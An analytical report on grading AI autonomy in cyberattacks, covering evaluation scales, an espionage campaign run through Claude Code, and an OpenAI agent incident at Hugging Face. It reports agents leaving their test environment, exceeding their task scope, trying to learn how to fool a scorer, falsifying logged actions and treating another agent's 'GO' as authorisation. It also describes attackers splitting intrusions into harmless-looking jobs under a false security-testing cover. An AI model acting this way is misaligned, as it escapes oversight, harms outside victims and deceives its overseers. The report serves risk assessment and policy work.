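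AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the maximum in its ranges, to keep its horizons measurable. The cap makes models easier to compare over time, but it understates what an attacker with a larger budget could get from them. The human completion times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI, which can struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete some that take people hours.

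The AI does all the work in every task in such a suite. A system whose horizon grows from one hour to eight can finish harder tasks, but it doesn't do a larger share of the work. AISI's tasks are also self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, so they test component skills more than whole operations. Mythos Preview solved the 12-hour task every time but completed the 20-hour network attack in only 6 of 10 attempts.

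Suppose an attacker wants to carry out a 20-hour operation with a system that is reliable for 45 minutes at a time. If the work divides neatly, the attacker could hand it over in 27 pieces. With a system that is reliable for four hours, five pieces would do. The AI does all the hands-on work in both cases, so its share of the hours is the same, but its share of the decisions is larger with the second system because the attacker has to step in five times instead of 27. If one of the pieces needs a skill that the system lacks, the attacker will have to supply it, however long the system's time horizon is.

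## How would recent AI-run attacks be graded?

After a real attack, investigators have to work out from traces what the AI did and what people did, without the attackers' help.

### An espionage campaign with human approvals

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September of that year. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group responsible. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

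The attackers built a scaffold that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and handed them to copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless on its own, and the attackers claimed to be testing defences for a security firm. After a person specified the target, Claude surveyed the network, looked for flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and reported back. It did not proceed until a person approved the break-in. People also authorised the use of stolen credentials on especially sensitive systems and made the final decision about which data to take.

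| Scale | Grade | What the grade depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches | Level 3 | Claude planned, scanned and exploited, repaired nothing and waited for approval |
| COAST, operational level | CL3 or CL4 | Whether the code Claude wrote counts as a new tool |
| COAST, capability level | Unknown | Whether the attackers could have switched the approvals off |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Level 2 or 3 | Whether a few approvals per target amount to "minimal" intervention |
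| Ee and colleagues' definition | Probably does not qualify | Whether the system could have run for weeks without supervision |

Only the Level 3 grade is well supported. The evidence on COAST's operational level is mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote custom exploit code, but also that the operation relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools.

The capability level is even harder to grade, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the approvals were a setting or a fixed part of the scaffold. The attackers had good reason to keep them, since Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including credentials that did not work, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They would not lower a COAST grade, though, because a system that acts without asking is just as autonomous when the credentials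 it uses are invented.

### 80 to 90% of what?

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but its accounts differ on what that work includes. In the full report, the company applies the figure to "tactical" work and puts the human contribution at 10 to 20% of "total effort". In a shorter account on its website, it applies the figure to the whole campaign. The campaign also included choosing the targets and building the scaffold, which were hardly tactical, so if the figure covers only tactical work, AI's share of the whole campaign was lower.

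Anthropic did not publish the calculation. It inferred the share from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. It could see only what passed through Claude, so the share leaves out anything the attackers did with other software or discussed among themselves. Other details in the two accounts rule out some readings.

The 80 to 90% figure is very unlikely to be Claude's share of actions. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. If each of the 30 targets was a separate campaign, people made at most 180 of these decisions. If those 180 were 10 to 20% of all actions, Claude took only 720 to 1,620, but it made thousands of requests at the peak alone. Unless people did far more than approve Claude's work, Claude's share of the actions was above 90%.

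The figure of four to six human interventions is per campaign, but *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on autonomous cyber defence, summarises the same operation in a way that suggests people stepped in only that many times across all thirty targets.

A share of stages would fit. Anthropic divides the operation into six phases, and people led only the first, in which they chose and entered the target. The other five make up 83% of the phases. A share of time might also fit. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours and a person reviewed it for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude extracted data for two to six hours and a person reviewed it for 5 to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the combined time is therefore between 86% and 99%, not counting the hours people spent building the scaffold.

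Anthropic estimated how many critical decisions people made but not how many Claude made, so nobody outside the company can calculate Claude's share.

It is unclear from Anthropic's two accounts whether AI or a person led the last stage of the attack. Anthropic's 2025 report lists downloading a database's contents among Claude's autonomous actions, with a person approving afterwards what to take. Guru and colleagues, writing for Anthropic seven months later, report that a person directed the final download. The two accounts may refer to different downloads.

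### One intrusion with four autonomous shares

In this invented case, a gang uses an AI system to break into a freight company. The attack takes 2,000 actions across seven stages. It involves 60 hours of labour, counting the AI's part as the time a skilled person would have needed. Eight major decisions shape the result.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which company to attack | People |
| What to steal | People |
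| Which way in to try | AI |
| Whether to break in | People |
| How to stay inside | AI |
| Which machine to move to next | AI |
| Whether to use an administrator's password | People |
| When to take the data and leave | People |

People lead the first and last stages, take ten actions and work for six hours, mostly reading the AI's reports. The autonomous share is

share = 1 − (human part / whole),

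and it depends heavily on the whole.

| What is counted | Human part | Whole | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10 | 2,000 | 99.5% |
| Hours of labour | 6 | 60 | 90% |
| Stages led | 2 | 7 | 71% |
| Major decisions | 5 | 8 | 37.5% |

All four figures are correct. A newspaper could report that AI carried out 99.5% of the attack, and the AI's developer could reply that people made most of the decisions.

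The AI's share of actions is the easiest measure to inflate. If the system took another 2,000 actions to scan the network again needlessly, its share would rise to 99.75% and the freight company would be no worse off. Counting stages gives a five-minute stage led by a person the same weight as one that takes a week. Decisions bear most directly on who is in control, but someone has to judge which ones are major. If every choice of which file to open counted, the AI's share of decisions would be close to its share of actions.

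Hours of labour matter most to anyone worried about the number of attacks. If AI does a fraction a of the labour, the same people can run

M = 1 / (1 − a)

times as many attacks. At 90% the gang can attack ten freight companies in the time that one would have taken by hand, and at 80% it can attack five. If Anthropic's 80 to 90% refers to labour, the two ends of the range therefore differ by a factor of two in the number of victims. Someone who mistook 99.5% of the actions for 99.5% of the labour would expect 200 times as many attacks instead of ten.

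Hours are only useful here if the AI's work is converted into the time a human would need. Suppose the system did its 54 hours' worth of work in three hours. Measured by clock time, it would have supplied three of the nine total hours, so its speed would reduce its share to a third.

### Anthropic's scores for 832 accounts

Anthropic has also graded attackers without using the percentage of the work done by AI. In their June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues combined three parts into a risk score from 0 to 100.

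| Part | Maximum points | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could help with the harm, and how much the interface allowed the user to automate |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential harm |

The espionage group had the top score, 100, and used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16. But the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with the score (0.27) and accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill was about as weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28).

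The kind of technique mattered more. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a network averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This is partly expected, because the score includes impact and someone moving inside a victim's network is closer to doing harm than someone writing malware.

According to Guru and colleagues, the espionage group stood out for how it orchestrated its attack. Its scaffold linked the attack stages and let Claude choose each next move based on what it had just found. No part of the score measures this directly, and ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, has no entry for it. The researchers noticed it by examining the case.

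That supports grading autonomy, but the evidence comes from one actor. The study doesn't say how many other accounts had built similar scaffolds and scored low. Using an agent didn't in itself set an actor apart, since 80% of the actors had misused Claude Code.

Anthropic was also scoring its own users. It selected accounts that it could describe in enough detail, its classifiers and investigators supplied much of the score, and Claude graded the users' technical skill. Outsiders can't regrade an account from the anonymised results. The company might prefer low scores because they make its products look safer, or high scores because they make its investigators look necessary. The researchers did run one useful check by removing technical skill from the score, and the top six actors stayed in the same order. This check doesn't test the other parts of the score, which also came from Anthropic.

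The lack of outside checks matters most for the trend in risk scores. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. To judge how much, an outsider would need to see the accounts, including those that Anthropic left out.

### An attack that nobody ordered

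In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stated in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real-world attack from end to end, a statement that is now out of date. They knew of the espionage campaign but did not count it because people had chosen its targets and approved its break-ins.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven an intrusion into the company's network "end to end". Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, did not know whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI disclosed that they were its own.

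OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to break into a program through a specified flaw. The models worked in a sealed environment with some safeguards off so the company could measure their full ability. There were 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved, and some exercises may be impossible.

OpenAI's technical report describes how agents that were meant to work alone began leaving each other messages in a shared software store, then used a zero-day in that store to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that people had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of the network to having administrative control of several others.

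OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw in each exercise. Many had already found the answers another way but believed that an automated scorer would check their method and fail them. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the answers they already had would have passed.

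The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the incident the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Whether it was a complete end-to-end operation depends on the agents' goal. OpenAI concluded that the agents had achieved their objectives, but Wijk and colleagues found that they never discovered a general way to fool the scorer, and that many of their runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped abruptly on 12 July. The agents therefore obtained private data but not the result they wanted it for.

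It did not remain an isolated case. According to *BlueSTAR*, Anthropic reported three further incidents of the same class days later.

The evidence is much better than for the espionage campaign. The victim published its own account, and the outside researchers had about 1,300 transcripts covering, by their estimate, a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. But OpenAI set the investigation's dates and could redact non-public information. The researchers had six days and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. One of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two that had taken part in the attack. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. The falsifications found were small and obvious, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

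### Grading the Hugging Face intrusion

No person took, led or approved any known step of the break-in, so every way of counting gives an autonomous share of 100%, the same as for the Morris worm. OpenAI's staff did shape what happened by choosing the exercises, turning off safeguards and launching tens of thousands of agents. In late June, on-call staff had looked into suspicious activity from an earlier run and advised that it did not need to stop. But none of them directed an attack on Hugging Face.

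On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, the intrusion meets the criteria for planning, scanning and exploiting, but not for mitigating. That makes it Level 3, the same as an espionage campaign in which people approved every break-in. His written description of Level 5, where nobody intervenes, fits better, but it also requires a system to work in all conditions, which one successful intrusion cannot show.

Shahriar and colleagues would put the attack at Level 3, their highest level. Ee and colleagues' definition is harder to apply. The agents coordinated with one another, took over outside computers and exploited zero-days, which Ee and colleagues class as an OC4 technique. But the attack lasted days, and their definition requires a system that can operate for weeks or months.

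The agents seem to fit COAST's CL5 only in part. They wrote new tools and asked no person for permission, but a CL5 system works within a goal and scope that a person set at the start. OpenAI had told the agents to solve an exercise through a specific flaw, inside a specific environment. They tried to make the exercise look solved instead, and they left the environment. SAE's levels would have a similar limitation if a driverless car left the closed track it was told to lap, because they would record only that nobody else was steering.

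Most of the other scales have the same difficulty. In SAE's standard, the user chooses the destination. Ghanem assumes that a person has set limits on each action, and OWASP wrote its draft standard for platforms that test systems with the owner's permission. A higher level on these scales means that a system needs less help with a job somebody gave it. None of them has a level for a system that takes on a different job. Ee and colleagues anticipated a system that escapes its operator's control, but a system either meets their definition or doesn't, with no grades for how far it has strayed.

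COAST's distinction between capability level and operational level doesn't fill the gap either, because the agents exercised more autonomy than OpenAI had given them. A report of the incident would need to state that difference and the conditions in which it arose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in tests after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. The chance that a model exceeds its scope can therefore change enormously while its abilities stay the same.

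It is also unclear what to grade. One agent on the message board issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed work down from there. Another agent stopped before attacking Hugging Face because the company was outside its exercise. A fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped took this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part.

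Taken alone, the agent that stopped to wait for approval before a high-impact action looks like a CL4 system. But the group had no human approver. Someone who graded the agents one at a time could find an approval step and record a lower level, even though the approval came from another copy of an AI system, which had no authority to give it.

Kang and colleagues' framework for defensive agents comes closest to recording what went wrong. Its O term, for actions outside the declared domain, would be 1 from the moment the agents left their test environment. The framework also accounts for how likely a qualified person was to stop the agents in time. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to its response on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

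## Does a scale settle whether to count skills or whole operations?

Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could grade a complete attack. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually has only test results. Some cover component skills and some cover whole operations, and people disagree about which results show danger. A graded scale might end the disagreement by including both.

### The case for a single line

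Suppose evaluators list the stages of an attack and record how much of each one a system does without a person. A model that only writes exploits does one stage unaided, so it belongs near the bottom of the scale. A system that runs a whole attack belongs at the top. A system that handles four of seven stages belongs in between, though a yes-or-no rule about complete operations would not cover it.

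On this view, skills and whole operations are different points on the same scale. People who worry about skills want safeguards to start at a lower point than people who worry about operations do, but both can use the same record. They no longer have to argue about what to count, only about where safeguards should start. Evidence can help them decide, such as how much damage attackers have done with systems at each point.

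A single scale works best when abilities come in a fixed order. Anyone who can run a marathon can also run a mile, so the longest distance a runner can cover sums up their endurance quite well. Psychologists call this kind of ranking a Guttman scale. DFRLab assumes a similar order for hacking when it reasons that a model must be able to help with every stage before it can manage the stages alone.

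Recent results give some support to the idea that individual skills and the ability to carry out whole operations rise together. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In long, multi-stage attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for Sol. In Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index, too, the same model led on both flaw-finding and attack stages. If the two abilities always rose together, it would hardly matter which one a rule counted.

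But some abilities lag behind. In Irregular's tests of short, single tasks, Astra's success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its success rate in evasion was 52%, up from 51%. An attacker who mainly needed to stay hidden would have gained almost nothing from switching to the newer model, although it was clearly better at hacking overall.

### A share needs a whole

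An autonomous share is a fraction, so its value depends on the denominator. Using a complete attack as the denominator already assumes that the scale should count whole operations. A model that only finds a flaw in a bank's software has then completed one stage of seven, or 14%, however hard the flaw was to find. If the denominator is the task at hand, the same model scores 100%, but so does a simple program that only guesses passwords.

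Designers could give harder stages more weight. Suppose a standard attack takes an expert 600 hours, with 540 spent finding a new flaw and writing code to exploit it, and 10 on each of the other six stages.

| How the stages count | System that does only the flaw stage | System that does only the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 14% | 86% |
| By expert hours | 90% | 10% |

The weights reverse the order. They also bring back component skills, because a weight of 540 hours is a judgement that one skill matters far more than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues made the same judgement when they looked for bottlenecks. People who disagreed with them about skills would now disagree about the weights, and a weight is harder for outsiders to notice than a sentence in a safety rule.

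Weights also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a trial in which the model took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the core of a widely used operating system and turn one into a working exploit. If many attackers could buy that kind of help, finding flaws would stop being a bottleneck, and a scale based on difficulty would have to give it less weight. A system that only found flaws would then rank lower, even though it hadn't changed.

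It is also hard to know beforehand which tasks an AI will find difficult. Irregular sorted its 226 challenges by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, though the gaps are small enough that chance may explain some of them. The elite challenges were harder, but these results don't support giving a hard challenge twice the weight of a medium one.

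The choice between counting parts and counting wholes also arises within a single skill. ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, gives partial credit for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. ExploitGym, the test whose exercises led to the Hugging Face intrusion, gives credit only for a complete exploit. A model that often gets halfway would do much better on ExploitBench than on ExploitGym, even though both tests measure roughly the same skill.

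COAST includes a skill more openly. The step from CL3 to CL4 depends on making new tools, while the need for human approval stays the same. Moving up is therefore evidence of programming ability, not of greater independence.

### Two systems with the same average

System A finds new flaws and writes code to exploit them, but needs a person at every other step. System B runs whole attacks by itself, using only known flaws. Testers give each system a mark out of 100 for its skill at finding flaws and another for its autonomy across the whole attack.

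| | Skill | Autonomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| System B | 30 | 80 | 55 |

A scores higher on a skill test and B scores higher on an autonomy scale. Averaging the two gives them the same score, as it did with Magpie and Lynx, and hides a difference that matters to defenders. B threatens organisations that are slow to install updates, and it can attack hundreds of them at once. Those organisations can protect themselves by updating, but that doesn't help against the flaws A finds, because no updates exist for them yet. However, whoever uses A needs enough skilled staff to do the rest of the work. A hospital that knew only that a system had scored 55 could not tell whether to hurry its updates or watch its network more closely.

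A rule can keep the skill and autonomy scores separate and apply a safeguard if either is high enough. The table compares such a rule with two others and adds System C, which scores 70 on both.

| The rule applies if | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 60 | No | No | Yes |
| Both marks are at least 60 | No | No | Yes |
| Either mark is at least 75 | Yes | Yes | No |

The "either" rule acts on a system's higher mark, so weakness in one respect can't cancel out strength in another. Its designers don't have to decide how many points of autonomy are worth one point of skill, but they have to choose a cutoff for each mark. The rule misses C, which is fairly strong in both respects, though a third condition could cover it.

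Attackers can also use A and B together. If A finds a new flaw and B can use the resulting code in an attack, the pair has roughly A's 90 for skill and B's 80 for autonomy. A rule based on the average, or on both marks, would clear each system separately and leave an attacker free to combine them. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes a similar danger, that a user combines individually permissible steps across several accounts, products and tools. The risk of combination is a good reason to prefer the "either" rule wherever attackers can choose between models.

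### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses this kind of rule. Each of its two cyber levels has a clause about a skill and a clause about an operation, and a model reaches the level by meeting either one.

| Level | Skill clause | Operation clause |
|---|---|---|
| High | "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" |
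| Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, "without human intervention" | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", from only a high-level goal |

System A could reach Critical through the skill clause if it found flaws of every severity in enough well-protected systems. System B could reach High if it could get into reasonably hardened networks using only known flaws. B would probably not reach Critical, because known flaws are unlikely to work against hardened targets and the operation clause requires novel strategies. OpenAI's rule could therefore rank A above B, the opposite of their order on an autonomy scale.

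OpenAI requires novelty on the grounds that new kinds of attack are unpredictable and scarce, and generally the most serious threat. The requirement also makes the two clauses overlap, since devising a novel strategy takes skill, which the operation clause therefore partly measures. The skill clause, in turn, includes autonomy because it specifies "without human intervention".

The wording of a level can also change while its name stays the same. The clauses above come from the framework's second version, of April 2025. Eight months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) described High models as those that could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Either ability was still enough, but the one about operations now required assistance instead of automation. A model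 with no autonomy could therefore be High under this description if it gave a human intruder very good advice.

### How OpenAI rated Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach that level. The post gives both clauses without specifying which one Astra met, but its summary closely follows the skill clause. According to that summary, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

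The evidence in the post also concerns that skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. In expert-supervised trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. None of these tests involved moving through a company's network to reach a goal, so OpenAI appears to have relied on the skill clause.

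With an "or" rule, a model stays below a level only if it fails both clauses. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, Sol fell short of the skill clause because it could find only flaws and pieces of exploits, and of the other clause because it could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks against hardened targets.

A rule that counted only whole operations might have taken longer to apply to Astra. On 1 December, three months after the rating, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. OpenAI could have commissioned a similar test sooner, and it already had Irregular's results on multi-stage scenarios. Even so, the case supports the argument that skill tests give earlier warning. Someone who insisted on the operation clause could still object that Zero Energy had nobody to respond to the intrusion.

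Whether Astra meets either clause also depends on what "hardened" means. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI considered the browser and operating system in its own trials to be hardened. These findings are compatible if "fully hardened" is a stricter standard, but neither company published a definition that would let an outsider check. A more detailed scale of autonomy wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about the target.

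In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company also rated this model Critical, up from High for its previous cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, presents it as a model for finding and validating exploitable flaws. In an early project it found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity.

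OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. In Irregular's tests, a model that OpenAI had trained for a component skill made its clearest gain on the kind of work that operations require. One comparison can't establish why, but a plausible explanation is that finding a difficult flaw also takes long periods of planning, failing and trying something else.

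### Is autonomy a condition or a separate scale?

The words "without human intervention" suggest that a rule may not need a separate autonomy scale. Autonomy might instead be a condition for getting credit for a hacking skill, just as swimming without armbands can be a condition for earning a 50-metre badge.

OpenAI's experts noted that a person normally directs an AI agent in vulnerability research, shares ideas with it, points it to familiar parts of the software and keeps it out of dead ends. In their trials of Astra, the experts could only supervise for safety and check the results. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools, and could use up to 64 subordinate agents.

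This condition can require a great deal of independence. Astra spent 41 hours on the browser exploit, and GPT-6 Astra's median time to complete Zero Energy was 42.6 hours. Grading autonomy by hours of unaided work would put the two almost level, although the exploit was a component skill and Zero Energy took the model through a network.

Even so, a system that meets the condition for one skill may not be able to link the stages of an attack. System A looks for flaws entirely alone, but testers gave it only 20 for autonomy because they scored the whole attack, and it needs a person at all the other steps.

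The browser trial also shows that a yes-or-no condition can be hard to apply. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the released product's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. The experts gave it no technical ideas, but they noticed the problem and set a new goal. OpenAI treated the work as autonomous. A stricter evaluator could disagree, but both could see from a graded record that people had stepped in once in 41 hours.

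A strict condition also excludes the assisted work that OpenAI describes as normal. A model that needs one hint a day would fail it, even if the model cut an expert's search for a zero-day from three months to a week, letting the expert find about 13 times as many. A rule that excludes such a model would be of little use to people who count skills because AI speeds up human attackers.

OpenAI's framework also has a separate category for autonomy. "Long-range Autonomy" is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. It is a "research category", so OpenAI studies the ability but has not yet set High and Critical levels for it. The company worries that a model with both this ability and strong hacking skills could get past the barriers and monitoring meant to contain it.

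Both ways of using autonomy are reasonable. A criminal who misuses a model can supply some of the direction it lacks, so a lack of autonomy offers limited protection against misuse. A model that acts against its developer's wishes has nobody to help it and can go only as far as its own autonomy allows. A separate autonomy rating is therefore more informative about loss of control than about misuse.

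### Several ratings instead of one

A single scale doesn't settle whether to count skills or whole operations, because people have to decide that before they can calculate a position on the scale. Supporters of graded ratings could reply that evaluators should publish a profile, a set of separate ratings with no overall score. Irregular's results for Astra already look much like such a profile.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
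|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
| Multi-stage operations | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

A profile with separate scores lets people who count skills use the flaw scores and people who count operations use the multi-stage score, without either group having to accept the other's weights. It also lets them test each other's claims. If skill tests give early warning, high scores on single tasks should come before high scores on operations. GPT-5.6 Sol fits that pattern, with 85% on flaws and 27% on multi-stage operations, but this is weak evidence because the single tasks may have been easier.

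A profile serves both sides well as a record, but a developer still has to turn it into a decision. The obvious method is to extend the "either" rule and act if any rating is too high, which leads to more false alarms. If each of n ratings has an independent 5% chance of wrongly indicating danger, the chance of at least one false alarm is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each rating had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe system, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 10% with two ratings and 34% with eight. Real errors would probably overlap, because a badly designed scaffold or a leaked set of answers can affect several tests at once, so the true figure might be lower. A developer could also raise the cutoff for each rating, but would then miss more systems that are dangerous in only one respect.

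Every extra rating also takes money and expert time, because someone has to build realistic targets, check that the model solved the task honestly and replace tests that have become too easy. ExploitBench could no longer measure improvement in Astra, which got full marks even at its lowest reasoning setting. A large developer can afford to keep replacing tests, but a small one might have to leave parts of its profile blank, and readers could mistake a blank for a low score. Companies may also advertise whichever rating suits them, as carmakers do with levels of driving automation.

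The list of useful ratings can also keep growing. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives a model a difficult exercise surrounded by other services that are easy to break into. Any attack on those services counts as going out of bounds. According to Riley, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did this in 0.07% of graded runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%.

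On this measure GPT-6 Cyber is much safer than its predecessor, but OpenAI gave it the higher cyber rating because the rating measures what a model can do. Neither a skill score nor an operation score would show the improvement. A profile could include it, but someone would have to decide whether staying within bounds should offset greater ability. It might for a company worried about its own agents, but not for one worried about criminals, who can tell the model to attack.

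## Where does the threshold go once a scale is adopted?

However finely a company grades an AI model, it still has to make yes-or-no decisions about whether to release the model, turn on monitoring, and give a customer access to the model's hacking functions. Someone has to choose the threshold grade for each decision. A six-level scale such as COAST has five boundaries to choose from, and each would give a quite different rule.

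| Duties begin at | Systems the rule would cover |
|---|---|
| CL1 | Almost any scanner that repeats an operation by itself |
| CL2 | Scripted tools that chain several operations |
| CL3 | AI agents that choose their own next step, even if a person approves the risky ones |
| CL4 | Agents that also write new tools to use on the target |
| CL5 | Agents that ask nobody for approval |

A rule that began at CL5 would have missed the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, because people approved the break-ins. If the rule began at CL4 instead, lawyers could argue for months over whether the code Claude wrote counted as a new tool.

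Most rules also impose more than one duty. Suppose a regulator has three duties, which from mildest to strictest are monitoring, vetting customers and halting development. Each can begin at any of the five boundaries, as long as a stricter duty never begins before a milder one. That allows 35 possible rules, so two countries could adopt the same scale and still regulate very differently.

### What extra steps gain

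A single threshold is a blunt way to match duties to danger. Suppose danger rises steadily along a scale from 0 to 100, and the right amount of duty rises with it from zero to three units. If all three units apply above a single threshold at 50, a system at 49 has no duties, though it should have almost one and a half units. The average gap between actual and appropriate duty across the scale is 0.75 units. Three thresholds at about 17, 50 and 83, each adding one unit, reduce it to 0.25.

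That gain depends on testers knowing each system's true score. The next calculation, which is this reference's own, includes measurement error. It assumes that true scores are spread evenly along a scale of length L and that measurement errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The rule divides a total duty H among any number of cuts.

A system gets the wrong duty when a cut lies between its true score and its measured score. For an error of size e, that happens at any given cut to a fraction e/L of all systems. The average size of a normal error is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. A cut that carries a duty of h therefore misallocates 0.8 × h × s / L on average. If an error takes a system past several cuts, the system has too much duty at all of them or too little at all of them, so the amounts add up:

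average misallocated duty ≈ 0.8 × H × s / L.

The formula does not include the number of cuts, so dividing H into more steps leaves the average unchanged. (The formula does not account for the ends of the scale, where a cut has fewer systems on one side.) The number of steps does affect the size of individual mistakes. The table uses a 100-point scale, a standard deviation of 5 and three units of duty.

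| Systems with the wrong duty | One cut of three units | Three cuts of one unit, at 17, 50 and 83 | Three cuts of one unit, at 45, 50 and 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong by one unit | None | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| Wrong by two units | None | Almost none | 1.5% |
| Wrong by three units | 4.0% | Almost none | 0.1% |
| Average misallocated duty | 0.12 units | 0.12 units | 0.12 units |

Three well-spaced thresholds assign the wrong safeguards to three times as many systems as a single threshold does, but each error involves one safeguard instead of three. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the safeguards work together. If a dangerous model has monitoring but lacks customer vetting, the monitoring may still catch some attackers, so missing one safeguard could cause much less than a third of the harm of missing all three. But if an attacker needs only one gap, a model with two of the three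 safeguards may be no safer than a model with none.

Better measurement lowers the average misallocated duty. Halving s halves it, although if the error comes from chance, testers need about four times as many runs to do so. Each added cut brings less benefit than the last. In this example, the gap caused by having too few steps is 0.75 units divided by the number of cuts, so with six cuts it is about 0.125 units. That is already close to the 0.12 units caused by measurement error, which adding cuts cannot reduce.

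Real models cluster on the scale rather than spreading evenly, because developers release families of similar models and copy one another's methods. A threshold through the middle of a cluster misallocates more duty than the formula predicts, and one in a gap misallocates less. A regulator could look for a gap, but next year's models might fill it.

### Leaning towards caution

The formula gives equal weight to an unnecessary duty and a missing one. Most people who write safety rules worry more about the missing one, so they apply the duty a little early. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, calls this a safety margin. One form is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule that out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

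Suppose the cut is at 50 and the standard deviation is again 5.

| The duty applies from a measured score of | Systems that wrongly escape it | Systems that wrongly bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 45 | 0.4% | 5.4% |

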